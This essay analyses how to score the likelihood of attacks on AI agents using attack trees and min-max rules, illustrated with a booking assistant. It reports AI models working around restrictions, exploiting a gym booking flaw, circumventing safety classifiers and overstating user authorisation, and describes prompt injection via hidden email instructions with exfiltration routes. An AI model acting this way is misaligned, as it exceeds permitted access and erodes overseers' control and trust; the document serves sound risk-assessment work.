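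Some systems detect an action early enough to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The block lowers the likelihood that the attempt succeeds, and the alert helps people respond afterwards.

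Later reviews can take much longer to find a problem. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August 2026 its staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic could then notify the affected organisation, but the unauthorised access had already happened.

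Detection can reduce the likelihood of success over a period, even if it never stops a successful attempt, because it can end a series of attempts. In the earlier example, each of the customer's emails has a 5% chance of working. If every failed email also has a 50% chance of alerting the developer, who then blocks the customer for good, the customer's chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5), or about 10%, compared with 64% for 20 attempts without detection. The benefit disappears if the customer can write from a new address.

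Recovery reduces the harm from an incident. When the booking agent wrongly cancels paid bookings, a backup can restore the database records, but it cannot recall the cancellation notices, and the payment system may already have tried to issue refunds. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person approve each database change before it becomes permanent. Approval can prevent the database from being corrupted, so it lowers the likelihood estimate, while the backup lowers the impact estimate.

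### Agents that work around a restriction

Accidental sources seem easier to control than attackers, because only attackers look for another way in when they are blocked. MATRA's low rating for the faulty database command under a read-only account depends on the assumption that the agent stops when the database refuses the command.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, gives reasons to doubt that assumption. It groups the actions into four categories:

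- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using web-address shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching pages

In the last two cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier.

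The password file in the booking assistant's workspace may give it such an alternative. The booking platform needs a database account that can write, and if the file holds that account's password, an agent that meets a read-only refusal could log in again with full access. This could happen without an attacker, while the agent was trying to finish a task. The low rating is therefore justified if the developer also removes the credentials from the agent's reach, since the read-only control does not restrict the second account.

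OpenClaw itself has behaved this way outside a laboratory. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian user who asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which the user had not asked it to do.

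None of this gives a probability for the booking platform. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report omits how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reviewed and what share of runs contained such behaviour. Anthropic says that new tooling blocked every case it described. This is encouraging, but it does not measure how often the tooling would stop a new kind of workaround. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tooling is reliable.

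Other reports do give counts, but the results depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for cases of unauthorised access and found only the four incidents already known. The first figure comes from a hacking task with open internet access and the second from a pool that includes many tasks where such an incident could not happen, so neither is an estimate for an assistant that manages bookings.

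Monitoring data reflect routine work more closely. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs). If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the events were independent, an agent producing 200 completions a day would have a 63% chance of at least one circumvention in 50 days, or 10,000 completions. The true rate is lower by an unknown amount, and most circumventions might do no harm. Even so, the result is too high to justify assuming that an agent will always stop at a barrier.

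An upgraded model may also resist attackers better without respecting restrictions any better. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those two models, reports improved resistance to prompt injection. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a task, including by overstating what the user had authorised. A developer who upgrades the model might be right to lower the rating for an injection step but keep or raise the rating for the accidental one.

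### What a residual rating should record

A reader should be able to reconstruct the rating from its record. The example below covers one step on the booking platform, in which the agent follows instructions in a malicious customer's email. The test results and thresholds are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Exact model version, tools and permissions |
| Controls | Model's resistance and text filter, both confirmed to be on during the test |
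| Evidence | 3 successes in 300 attempts, with both controls running together |
| Attackers | Testers could revise their emails after each failure |
| Definition of success | Agent starts any action that the email requested |
| Exposure | Up to 20 emails in six months |
| Calculation | 1% per email, 18% over the period if attempts are independent |
| Level | Low, with moderate starting at 20% |
| Reasons to reassess | New model, new tool, changed filter, or more than 20 emails |

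The exposure entry matters here because the chance is close to the 20% threshold. At 23 emails it passes that threshold and the rating becomes moderate. For an accidental step, the record should give the number of tasks or completions instead of the number of emails, and list any other credentials, tools or accounts through which the agent could reach the same result.

Many assessors will have no suitable test results. They can still use MATRA's default of high, as long as they label it as a default. Otherwise a later reader cannot tell whether "high" means that attacks regularly succeeded or that nobody had tested the step.

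## Combining the ratings with min and max

Once every attack step has a likelihood rating, the assessor applies the min–max rule, giving each OR node the highest rating among its branches and each AND node the lowest. The assessor rates each node after all its branches, so one pass from the leaves to the root rates the whole tree.

The trees that Van hamme and colleagues draw have a single AND node, at the root, where the two objectives meet. The calculation therefore fits on one line:

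likelihood at the root = min(highest step rating under objective 1, highest step rating under objective 2)

### Three scenarios from the OpenClaw deployment

The customer data theft (IS6) starts when a malicious customer sends a support email with an attachment. The attachment contains instructions hidden from human readers, for example as invisible characters. They direct the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out, which it can do in a single turn. The first objective, manipulating the model, is rated high. The second objective, getting the records out, takes the highest rating among its routes. It is also high, because the shell upload, the email and the image address all have a high residual likelihood, while the clickable link is moderate. The overall rating is the lower of the two objectives' ratings, so it is high too.

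In the database disruption (IS5), the query that pairs up all the bookings is one way to overload the database. The competitor's instruction could also make the agent read a whole table or open many database sessions at once. Both objectives have a high rating, so the root does too.

Accidental record corruption (IS8) requires both a model error, rated moderate, and a change to the data, rated high, so the root is rated moderate. A faulty command does no damage if it only reads records or if the database rejects it as invalid.

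| Scenario | Threat source | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Likelihood at the root | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS6, customer data theft | Malicious customer | High | High | High | 9 |
| IS5, database disruption | Competitor | High | High | High | 9 |
| IS8, record corruption | Accident | Moderate | High | Moderate | 6 |

All three scenarios have a high impact, which counts as 3 in the final multiplication.

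### Why the highest and the lowest

Van hamme and colleagues take the highest rating under each objective because they expect an attacker to take the easiest path. This assumes the attacker can find it. The malicious customer has probably never seen the developer's OpenClaw settings and may not know which ways out are open, but can ask the agent to try several in one email.

Taking the highest rating needs a different justification for accidents, because nobody chooses a route. If any one of several errors would cause the harm, the harm is at least as likely as the most likely of those errors.

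The method takes the lowest rating across objectives because every objective must succeed. Even if the agent nearly always obeys a customer's instructions, the customer will rarely steal records if the records rarely get out. This rule also assumes that the easier steps add no difficulty. That is true of skill, since a thief who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest. It is wrong for money, which is why Schneier added up the prices at AND nodes. For likelihood, the lowest rating is an upper limit, and the true value may be well below it.

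All the ratings in one tree must refer to the same threat source. Suppose a customer could easily plant an instruction but could not receive the records, while a competitor could receive the records but not plant the instruction. An assessor who rated each objective for the attacker better able to achieve it would give a high likelihood to an attack that neither could carry out alone. Van hamme and colleagues avoid this by assessing each tree for one source at a time.

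The paper's use of "weakest link" can be confusing because the term refers both to the lowest rating across objectives, which is the hardest part of the attack, and to the easiest path through the whole tree. Security engineers usually mean the second.

### What the rating at the root means

A set of attack steps is a complete attack if carrying out all of them is enough to reach the root. Under the min–max rule, the root is rated at least high exactly when some complete attack consists only of steps rated at least high. The same is true for every other level on the scale.

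The proof replaces every rating in the tree with "yes" if it is at least high and "no" otherwise. An AND node takes the lowest rating among its branches, so it gets a yes exactly when all of them do. An OR node takes the highest, so it gets a yes exactly when at least one of them does. Schneier used the same rules for "possible" and "impossible". The root therefore gets a yes exactly when the steps marked yes are enough to complete the attack.

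The small tree for the booking platform shows this at work. Suppose that hiding an instruction in a support email has a high rating and hiding one in a web page has a moderate rating. Suppose also that emailing the records out is low and sending them through an image address is moderate. There are four complete attacks:

| Complete attack | Ratings of its steps | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Support email, records leave by email | High, low | Low |
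| Support email, records leave by image address | High, moderate | Moderate |
| Web page, records leave by email | Moderate, low | Low |
| Web page, records leave by image address | Moderate, moderate | Moderate |

The min–max rule gives the root the lower of high and moderate, which is moderate. This is also the highest entry in the last column. Two of the attacks have no low steps, but none has only high steps.

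This reading makes a score easy to check. To check a high rating, a reviewer needs to examine only one complete attack whose steps are all rated high. If the rating is lower, the reviewer can ask for a set of steps, each rated below high, that includes at least one step from every complete attack. In the record corruption scenario, the model error alone is such a set, because the accident cannot happen without it.

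An analyst can also prune the tree to the attacks that matter by deleting every node rated below high. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk show that pruning by a test like this keeps the right attacks if, whenever a joint attack passes the test, all its parts pass, and whenever a choice passes, at least one of its alternatives does. The test "at least high" meets both conditions under the min–max rule.

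Deleting parts of an attack tree based on other quantities, such as cost, can remove steps from an attack that should be kept. In an example from Mauw and Oostdijk, stealing a password by looking over someone's shoulder takes three steps that cost 5 each. One way of drawing the tree groups two of the steps under a node that costs 10. If an analyst deletes everything that costs exactly 10, that node and its two steps disappear, leaving only one step. The full attack costs 15, so it should have survived.

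### Relabelling the levels

The min–max rule uses only the order of the ratings, so it selects the same level whether an assessor numbers low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 50. The result of the final multiplication by impact, however, depends on the numbers chosen.

Rankings by average can also change when the scale is relabeled, even if the scores stay in the same order. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) show this with two pairs of scores in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*. The pair 3 and 5 has an average of 4, and the pair 1 and 8 has an average of 4.5, so the second pair ranks higher. If 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7, while 1 and 8 stay the same, the four scores keep their order, but the averages are now 5.5 and 4.5, and the first pair ranks higher. Rankings by the lowest score don't change (3 against 1 becomes 4 against 1), and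 neither do rankings by the highest (5 against 8 becomes 7 against 8).

Their survey includes a theorem that leaves few alternatives to min and max. It concerns rules that meet two requirements:

- Raising one of the inputs never lowers the result.
- Relabelling the inputs, in any way that keeps their order, relabels the result in the same way.

On a scale with no fixed lowest or highest value, every such rule is a combination of min and max. With two inputs there are only four: return the first, the second, the lower, or the higher. If the order of the branches should not matter, only the last two remain. An AND node cannot be more likely than its least likely branch, so it gets the lower rating. An OR node cannot be less likely than its most likely branch, so it gets the higher one.

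With three or more branches, the theorem also permits rules such as taking the middle rating. This would be a poor choice for an AND node. If an attack needs three steps rated high, high and low, the middle rating is high even though one necessary step will probably fail.

The theorem applies to rules that must work for any number of levels. If a scale will always have exactly three levels, an assessor could use any of the 3⁹ (19,683) possible lookup tables for two inputs. MATRA's combination table is one of these, and it turns a low and a high into a moderate. A rule that meets the relabelling requirement can't do this, because it can only return the level of one of its inputs or a fixed end of the scale.

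If Van hamme and colleagues split moderate into two levels, the min–max rule would work without any change, but somebody would have to decide which of the two new levels the combination table should give for a low and a high. The score as a whole therefore depends on an assumption about spacing. That assumption enters when the assessor rates the steps, before min and max are applied.

The theorem also requires all the inputs to share one scale. Marichal and Mesiar show that if each input has its own scale, with no fixed endpoints, a rule that stays valid when each scale is relabelled separately can depend on only one of the inputs. Comparing two branches therefore makes sense only if "moderate" means the same in both. Suppose one team tests prompt injections and calls a 40% success rate moderate, while another tests database commands and calls 30% high. The lower level is moderate, so the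 injection looks harder, although the database command is less likely to succeed. MATRA attaches no figures to its likelihood levels, so assessors who divide the work need to agree on their own first.

### Redrawing the tree

Two analysts can describe the same attacks with different trees. One might draw the booking platform's tree as above, with two choices joined by an AND node. The other might put a single OR node at the root and list the four complete attacks below it. The table of complete attacks shows the calculation for the second tree, and both trees give a rating of moderate.

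This holds for every tree. Mauw and Oostdijk treat a tree as shorthand for a list of attacks, and ask which calculations give the same answer on the tree as on the list. They describe a calculation by its attribute domain, which consists of a set of values, an operation for alternatives and an operation for joint requirements. Neither operation may depend on the order or grouping of the branches. The answers agree if the joint operation also distributes over the one for alternatives, as multiplication does over addition in ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians call a structure of this kind a semiring. For min and max, distributing means:

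min(a, max(b, c)) = max(min(a, b), min(a, c))

The threshold argument also proves this equation. Each side is at least high exactly when a is at least high and at least one of b and c is too. The same is true at every other level.

Mauw and Oostdijk give two moves that, together with their reversals, can turn any attack tree into any other tree with the same list of attacks. An analyst can merge an AND node into the AND node directly above it, or copy an AND node once for each alternative below it. Neither move changes the value at the root if the operations form a semiring.

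The cost of defending against every attack fails the test when it is calculated in the same way. The defender can stop a joint attack by blocking only its cheapest step, so an AND node takes the minimum. To stop all the alternatives, the defender has to pay to block each one, so an OR node takes the sum. Suppose that on the booking platform, blocking each way of planting an instruction costs $1,000 and blocking each way of getting the records out costs $3,000. If the tree joins the two choices with an AND node, the result is $2,000, the lower of $2,000 and $6,000. If the tree lists the four attacks separately, the cheapest block for each costs $1,000, for a total of $4,000. The correct answer is $2,000. The $4,000 total counts each block twice because each planted instruction appears in two of the four attacks.

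MATRA's combination table would also fail if an assessor used it at AND nodes, because its result depends on how the ratings are grouped. If three necessary steps are rated low, low and high, combining the two lows first gives low, and combining that with the high gives moderate. Combining one low with the high first gives moderate, and combining that with the other low gives low. The min rule gives low in any grouping.

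The guarantee applies only to trees with the same steps and ratings. Analysts who divide the system into different steps, or rate a step differently, can still reach different scores.

### Steps shared by two branches

One attack step sometimes serves two objectives. An attacker who took over the developer's Telegram account could use it to instruct the agent and to read the customer records in its replies. The step would appear under both objectives, and a calculation that treats the appearances separately may count it twice.

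*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) uses costs to show the problem. In its example, step a or step b achieves the first objective, and step b or step c achieves the second. Steps a, b and c cost 3, 2 and 4. Step b achieves both objectives by itself, so the cheapest attack costs 2. But working up the tree gives each objective a cost of 2, for a total of 4.

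The min–max rule avoids the mistake. If the Telegram takeover is rated moderate and every other step is rated low, each objective is rated moderate, and so is the lower of the two. This is correct because the takeover is a complete attack.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that a single pass up the tree handles shared steps correctly for any semiring with two further properties. The first is that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged, as in min(x, x) = x and max(x, x) = x. Addition lacks this property, since 2 + 2 = 4. The second is that adding an unnecessary step to an attack doesn't change the overall result, as in max(x, min(x, y)) = x.

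In their example of the second property failing, the metric is the greatest difficulty an attack could involve, calculated by taking the maximum at both kinds of node. Step a, with difficulty 1, is enough to reach the root. A second route requires both a and a harder step b, with difficulty 2. The calculation gives 2, although no attacker needs b.

The proof also has a practical benefit, because the min–max rule still needs only one pass when a tree has shared steps. In such trees, even finding the smallest attack that works is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large tree.

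Some attacks require the same action twice. An attacker might need the agent to obey one email that plants a note in its memory and, a week later, another that uses the note. Under the min–max rule, obeying two emails gets the same rating as obeying one. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015) point out in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* that an interpretation based on "and" and "or" ignores how many times an action is repeated. The alternative is to record how many times each action occurs, which matters for quantities such as total time.

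Jhawar and colleagues also add a node for steps that must happen in a fixed order. In their example, an intruder has to gain an ordinary user's access to a file server before exploiting a flaw that gives full control. The order of the steps doesn't change the minimum of their ratings, but it does affect how the assessor should choose those ratings. The agent will hardly ever email customer records to a stranger unless it is already following the attacker's instructions, so a high rating for that email makes sense only if it means the chance of success once the manipulation has worked.

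### The same operations outside AI

Other quantities need other operations, depending on exactly what the analyst is asking. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) gives "What are the costs of the considered scenario?" as an example of a question too vague to answer by calculation. The analyst has to say whose costs are meant and whether to find the minimum, the maximum or the average. For a question about time, the analyst must state whether the steps run one after another or in parallel.

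| Question | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest cost of an attack? | Minimum | Sum |
| What is the shortest time, with steps one after another? | Minimum | Sum |
| What is the shortest time, with steps in parallel? | Minimum | Maximum |
| What is the lowest skill that is enough? | Minimum | Maximum |
| What is the greatest damage? | Maximum | Sum |
| What is the highest likelihood level that every step of some attack reaches? | Maximum | Minimum |

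The last row is the min–max rule with its question written out in full. It mirrors the row for skill because min and max swap places when an analyst rates steps by how easy they are instead of how much skill they require. The rule for skill appears in Mauw and Oostdijk and was well established long before anyone scored AI agents. MATRA applies the same two operations to likelihood instead, where several moderately difficult steps can together make an attack much harder than any one of them.

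Car makers also combine attack trees with ordered ratings. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009) drew attack trees for EVITA, a European research project on networks inside vehicles. The trees covered goals such as turning traffic lights green ahead of the attacker or braking a car without authorisation, and the team rated how much an attacker would need to carry out the attacks.

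Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, assessors rate the feasibility of attack paths. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), they may use attack trees to find the paths, then give each path one of four feasibility levels. These range from high, for a path that takes little effort, to very low, for one that takes very high effort. The standard does not require car makers to use the min–max rule. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against it, note that it does not specify exactly how to determine the feasibility rating. It recommends three methods, including one based on the attacker's effort and one based on CVSS.

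Rating a path as a whole, as Nagaraja and Bahsi also do for their healthcare assistant, can give a different result from rating its steps. Two steps that each take medium effort may add up to a path that takes high effort, so an assessor could give the path low feasibility. An assessor who rated the steps separately and kept the lowest rating would give it medium feasibility. The path rating can include the accumulated effort, but a reviewer cannot tell from that rating alone which step was responsible for it.

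### The number of steps and routes

The number of branches below a node has no effect on the min–max rule, provided that the extra branches have the same rating as the existing ones:

| Structure | One branch | Ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary steps, all moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Alternative routes, all moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

One advantage of the min and max rules is that an analyst can split a step into five smaller ones, each with the original rating, without changing the score. This is because the lowest or highest of several equal ratings is that same rating, a property that also protects against double counting. If the rule added or multiplied ratings, a more detailed tree could change the score even when the system stayed the same.

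MATRA's trees leave out some detail of this kind. In the customer data theft, the agent has to query the database before it can send the records anywhere, but the query is not a separate objective. If Van hamme and colleagues added it as a third objective, the root would still be high unless they rated the query moderate or low.

The min and max rules can give very different trees the same score. Eight of the nine OpenClaw scenarios have a high impact, and with three likelihood levels their only possible scores are 3, 6 and 9, so at least three of them must share a score. The data theft and the database disruption both score 9 in the default configuration. A developer deciding which of the two to work on first can't use the scores to choose, even though the two trees contain different numbers of attack routes.

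Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the min–max rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend looking at the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible steps in the tree, as well as the easiest path, but they do not score the attack surface. A simple addition would be to report how many separate routes reach the rating at the root. The person deciding what to fix could then distinguish a high rating reached through one route from one reached through six.

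Counting routes would address only half of the problem, because additional routes make the harm more likely but additional necessary steps make it less likely. The rating of a tree with many of both could be too low or too high, and the levels alone do not show which.

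## How the min–max result differs from a probability

If an assessor replaced low, moderate and high with probabilities and kept applying the min–max rule, the number at the root would be the probability of the harm only when the steps depended on one another in a particular way. Otherwise it could be too high or too low, depending on how many steps and routes the tree has and how strongly they are linked.

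### Bounds on joint and alternative events

The probability that two events both occur depends on how much they overlap as well as on their separate probabilities. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, illustrates this with two circles inside a square of area 1. Each circle represents an event, and its area is the event's probability, 0.29 for one and 0.22 for the other. Moving the circles changes their overlap but not their areas.

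| Position of the circles | Both events occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller circle inside the larger | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Overlap equal to the product (independence) | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| No overlap | 0 | 0.51 |

The overlap can never be larger than the smaller circle, so the minimum is the most that an AND can be. Together the circles always cover at least the area of the larger one, so the maximum is the least that an OR can be. For events with probabilities a and b, the full limits are:

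max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ probability of at least one ≤ min(1, a + b)

The lower limit on the probability that two events both happen matters when each is likely. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, each fails 10% of the time, so at least one fails in at most 20% of cases and both succeed in at least 80%. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that these limits hold however the events depend on each other, and that nobody can tighten them without knowing something about that dependence.

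The min–max rule takes the top of the range of possible probabilities at every AND node and the bottom at every OR node. Its result is therefore never too low in a tree with only AND nodes and never too high in a tree with only OR nodes. MATRA's trees have an AND node at the root and OR nodes for alternative routes below it, so the two errors are in opposite directions.

### When the rule is exact

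Two events are nested if the more likely one occurs whenever the less likely one does. The probability that both occur is then the smaller of their two probabilities, and the probability that at least one occurs is the larger. If all the steps in a tree are nested, the min–max rule therefore gives the exact probability at the root.

The min and max rules can give the actual probability when attackers differ only in skill and each step needs a minimum skill. Suppose there are 100 possible attackers, of whom the best 50 could plant an instruction and the best 30 could get records out. The 30 are all among the 50, so if the attack needs both steps, an attacker picked at random succeeds with probability 0.3, the minimum of the two steps' probabilities. If either step were enough, the probability would be 0.5, the maximum.

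The same reasoning works for a tree of any size. The probability at the root is the share of attackers who have at least the minimum skill needed for a complete attack. Because fewer attackers meet a higher requirement, the usual rule for skill becomes the min–max rule for probabilities.

MATRA fits this case poorly. Van hamme and colleagues assess one threat source at a time and give it a single capability level, which removes most of the variation in skill before they combine any ratings. The remaining uncertainty is about whether the model obeys a particular email and whether a filter misses it, and skill gives no reason to expect those events to be nested.

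### Independent steps and routes

If steps are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is the product of their probabilities. Five required steps at 0.5 each give 0.03, while the min rule gives 0.5. For alternative routes, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their probabilities of failure, as with repeated attempts on a single step. Ten routes at 0.1 each give 0.65, while the max rule gives 0.1.

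| Number of steps or routes | All required, 0.5 each: min rule | All required: independent | Any one enough, 0.1 each: max rule | Any one enough: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

The min rule is much more accurate when every step is almost certain. If five required steps each have a 0.99 probability of success, the probability that all five succeed is between 0.95 and 0.99, however the steps depend on one another. If each has a probability of 0.8, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and it is about 0.33 if the steps are independent. An assessor might call both 0.8 and 0.99 high, so a reader can't tell from the label alone how far off the result could be.

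The max rule comes close to the probability when one route is far more likely than the others. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, a thief can get a PIN code by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or through a cryptographic attack whose two steps have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. The min–max rule gives 0.07. If the steps are independent and the thief tries both routes, the probability is 0.079.

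These errors can be large enough to change the likelihood level. On NIST's 100-point scale, read as percentages, two independent objectives at 80% are each rated high, but the chance of achieving both is 64%, which is moderate. Two independent routes at 20% are each rated low, but the chance that at least one works is 36%, which is also moderate.

### One tree worked in full

In an example tree, the attacker must achieve two objectives, planting an instruction and getting the records out. There are three ways to plant the instruction, each with probability 0.3, and two ways to get the records out, each with probability 0.4.

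| Calculation | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max rule | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Likeliest single attack | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| All routes tried, all independent | 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 | 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 | 0.42 |
| All routes tried, dependence positive or zero | 0.3 to 0.657 | 0.4 to 0.64 | 0.12 to 0.64 |
| All routes tried, dependence unknown | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |

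The most likely single attack uses one way in and one way out, so its probability is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 if the two steps are independent. An attacker who commits to the easiest path, as Van hamme and colleagues expect, therefore has a 12% chance of success, well below the 30% that min–max gives. The figure of 0.42 is the probability of success for an attacker who tries all five routes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues treat this total probability as a separate metric, calculated by adding the probabilities of every combination of successes and failures that reaches the root.

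Both ends of the widest range, 0 and 0.8, are possible. The probability is 0 if the three ways in all work in the same 30% of cases, the two ways out both work in the same 40%, and those two sets of cases don't overlap. It is 0.8 if no two ways in work in the same case, the two ways out never work in the same case, and every case where a way out works is also one where a way in works. Some way in then works in 90% of cases, and some way out in 80%. A range from 0 to 0.8 is correct but of little help in deciding what to fix.

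An analyst can often narrow the range without measuring the dependence between events. Ferson and colleagues point out that the analyst may still be confident of its sign, for example because two parts share a manufacturer and a repair history. If the events at every node are at least as likely to occur together as independent events would be, the range narrows to 0.12–0.64.

Where the dependence lies matters as much as how strong it is:

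| Routes within each objective | The two objectives | Probability at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | Nested | 0.30 |
| Nested | Independent | 0.12 |
| Independent | Nested | 0.64 |
| Independent | Independent | 0.42 |

Dependence among routes makes the harm less likely, because a second route adds nothing if it works only when the first does. The harm becomes more likely when the objectives depend on each other, because an agent that achieves one is then more likely to achieve the other. Applying the min–max rule means assuming both kinds of dependence at full strength, so the result falls in the middle of the table.

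### Too low or too high

Van hamme and colleagues warn that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. It does so in the worked tree, where min–max gives 0.3 and the probability assuming independence is 0.42. But if each objective has only one route, min–max still gives 0.3 while the probability assuming independence drops to 0.12, so the rule overestimates the risk by a factor of 2.5.

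| Routes to objective 1 (0.3 each) | Routes to objective 2 (0.4 each) | Min–max | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The warning covers only the error at OR nodes, but the AND node at the root produces the opposite error. Van hamme and colleagues name formal composition under uncertainty as future work, and it would have to handle both errors.

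The overestimate is especially hard to avoid if the rating of the second objective already assumes that the attacker has achieved the first, as is natural on the booking platform. Multiplying the two chances then gives the probability of achieving both, even if the objectives are not independent. If the manipulation works half the time and a manipulated agent gets the records out 60% of the time, the theft succeeds 30% of the time, but the min rule gives 50%. With ratings of this kind, the min rule's result is too high unless one of the two chances is 0 or 1.

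The errors in min–max scores differ from tree to tree and can reverse a ranking, which matters even to an owner who accepts overestimates for the sake of caution. For example, a second tree with a single route to each objective, at 0.35 and 0.4, scores 0.35 under min–max and ranks above the worked tree. With independent steps, however, its probability is 0.14, a third of the worked tree's 0.42. An owner who followed the min–max ranking would start with the less likely harm.

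### Routes that share a model

Engineers who study machine failures have long worried about common causes. Ferson and colleagues explain that one fire or flood can disable several parts that were supposed to fail separately, and that in practice such failures can matter more than random faults in single parts. In an AI agent, the common cause is the language model. A support email and a web page are separate ways in, but the same model reads both, so wording that gets past it in one may well get past it in the other.

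The report from Sandia also gives a formula for partial dependence. If two events have the same probability p and a correlation of r, then:

probability of both = p² + r × (p − p²)

At r = 0 this is the product, as for independent events. At r = 1 it is p, which is also the minimum, as for nested events. A correlation of 0.7 therefore gives a value 70% of the way from the product to the minimum.

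Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of this size in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Ten agents running the same small open model chose between a true and a false answer to each question, and the errors of any two agents had a correlation of about 0.70. Across four different models, the correlation was about 0.40. The researchers calculated that ten agents with the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

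That last figure measures how much information a group's pooled answer contains, so an assessor should not treat it as the number of chances an attacker has to break in. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of obeying a malicious email, and that they all respond alike in 70% of cases and independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.7. At least one agent then obeys 27% of the time. That is far below the 65% for fully independent agents, but about twice what 1.4 independent agents would give.

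Applying the same mixture to the worked tree roughly shows how a shared model affects the score. If the routes within each objective have a correlation of 0.7 and the objectives are independent, the probability at the root is 0.19. With a correlation of 0.4, it is 0.28. Min–max is too high in both cases and becomes too low only when the correlation falls below about a third. These figures are not measurements of attacks, because the correlations come from small models answering trivia. They do show that min–max can still score a tree too high when it has several moderate routes.

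Using models from different companies may not make their failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, regardless of company. The 60% figure measures agreement only on questions both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both fail.

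*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Part of this correlation comes from how error is measured, because each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

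Jo (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than a simple independence calculation predicts, even with no meaningful dependence between them. This is a good reason to be careful about attributing their agreement to shared training. For an attack tree, though, shared difficulty has the same effect as any other dependence, because the assessor does not know in advance how good the attacker's email will be.

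Suppose half of all malicious emails are well written and work on each of two agents 90% of the time, while the other half work 10% of the time. The two agents respond independently to any given email. Each agent obeys half of all emails, so multiplying would give a 25% chance that both obey the same email. The true chance is 41%, because an email that works on one agent is probably well written and therefore likely to work on the other. An assessor who wanted to multiply would have to rate the two kinds of email separately.

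### Agents that influence one another

Agents can also become dependent by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An agent could comply by submitting honest code or reporting the fault. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

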